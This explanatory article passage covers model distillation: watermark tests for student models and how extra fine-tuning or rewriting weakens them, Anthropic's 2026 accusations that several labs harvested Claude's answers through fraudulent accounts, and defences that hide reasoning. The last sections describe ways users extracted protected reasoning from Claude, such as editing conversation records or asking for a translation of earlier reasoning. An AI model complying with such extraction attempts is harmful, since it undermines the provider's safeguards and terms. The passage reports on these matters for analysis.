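Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, hardly moved the weights in the watermark's direction. Neither rounding the weights to 8 bits nor deleting 10% of them helped a student evade the test. Ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning did help, and it also made the student better at mathematics. Developers often do such training anyway, so evading the test this way takes little extra effort. Rewriting the teacher's solutions before training had a similar effect. The mark stayed detectable in the weights, but the owner would need access to both the weights and the text that the suspect's developer had used.

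A positive result is still much stronger evidence than a general resemblance. A shared base model or a similar training goal would not make a student's answers match one secret key better than 999 others. Marked text from the public web might, but the test detected nothing when only a tenth of the training text carried the mark, so a few web pages are unlikely to trigger it. A positive result could also be innocent if the student's developer used a public collection of the teacher's answers or had a licence to train on them.

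Other methods alter the teacher's text to make it less useful for training. Chang and colleagues mention antidistillation sampling, which changes how the server picks tokens, and trace rewriting, which rewords the reasoning before the customer receives it. They object that these defences make the answers worse for ordinary customers or depend on spotting the collector in time. The kind of watermark they tested doesn't affect the quality of the text and lets the owner investigate later.

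### The accusations of 2026

The best-known accusations of distillation were not based on tests like these. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to individual researchers |
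| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The post attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It doesn't cite any answers from DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or MiniMax's models. The "behavioral fingerprinting systems" it mentions look for suspicious patterns in customers' requests to Claude.

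Evidence of this kind bears on who had access, which answers can't show. It also bears on whether they had permission, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and knows which accounts broke its terms. It is less direct evidence of what happened to the text afterwards, though the requests suggest it was used for training. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria, both of which are useful for building a model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

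None of this shows how much Claude's text contributed to the finished models. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, since some of them may have been tests or ordinary use. Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders cannot check its account. It has a commercial interest in the matter, and in the post it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. The post includes no reply from the accused companies.

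The later accusations were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. ThePrint reported that in September Anthropic raised the figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million between May and July. Both accusations again give counts of accounts and traffic, and the figures can't be added because the two periods overlap.

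Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven subjects, including distillation, and describes activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent live conversations with their customers to Claude and used Claude's responses as training data.

If that is true, routing is another possible explanation for a resemblance. A tester who questioned one of these services at the time might have received an answer that Claude had written. That answer would match Claude's profile, but it wouldn't be evidence of what the company's own model had learned. Both companies publish weights, so a tester could rule out routing by putting the same questions to a downloaded copy of the model.

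### Hiding the reasoning

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It is Anthropic's estimate based on what it could observe, so it excludes any distillers the company failed to notice.

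*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, describes three kinds of defence that contributed to Anthropic's progress against distillation. New accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which had been a way to make Claude reveal protected reasoning. Classifiers block attempts to extract this reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. They wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for the blocked requests.

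Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Chang and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted hidden reasoning from protected responses, and other work in which a model expanded short summaries into new reasoning nearly as useful for training.

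The defence also makes independent checks harder. Rawat and colleagues could not identify R1 as a teacher from its final answers, so researchers who see only Claude's summaries would probably struggle to confirm or refute an accusation involving Claude. Anthropic has the full text and, according to Chang and colleagues, has watermarked the output of Claude models released since August 2026. It could therefore test a suspected model for traces of its watermark, but others could check the result only if Anthropic shared the watermark key or let a trusted outsider run the test.
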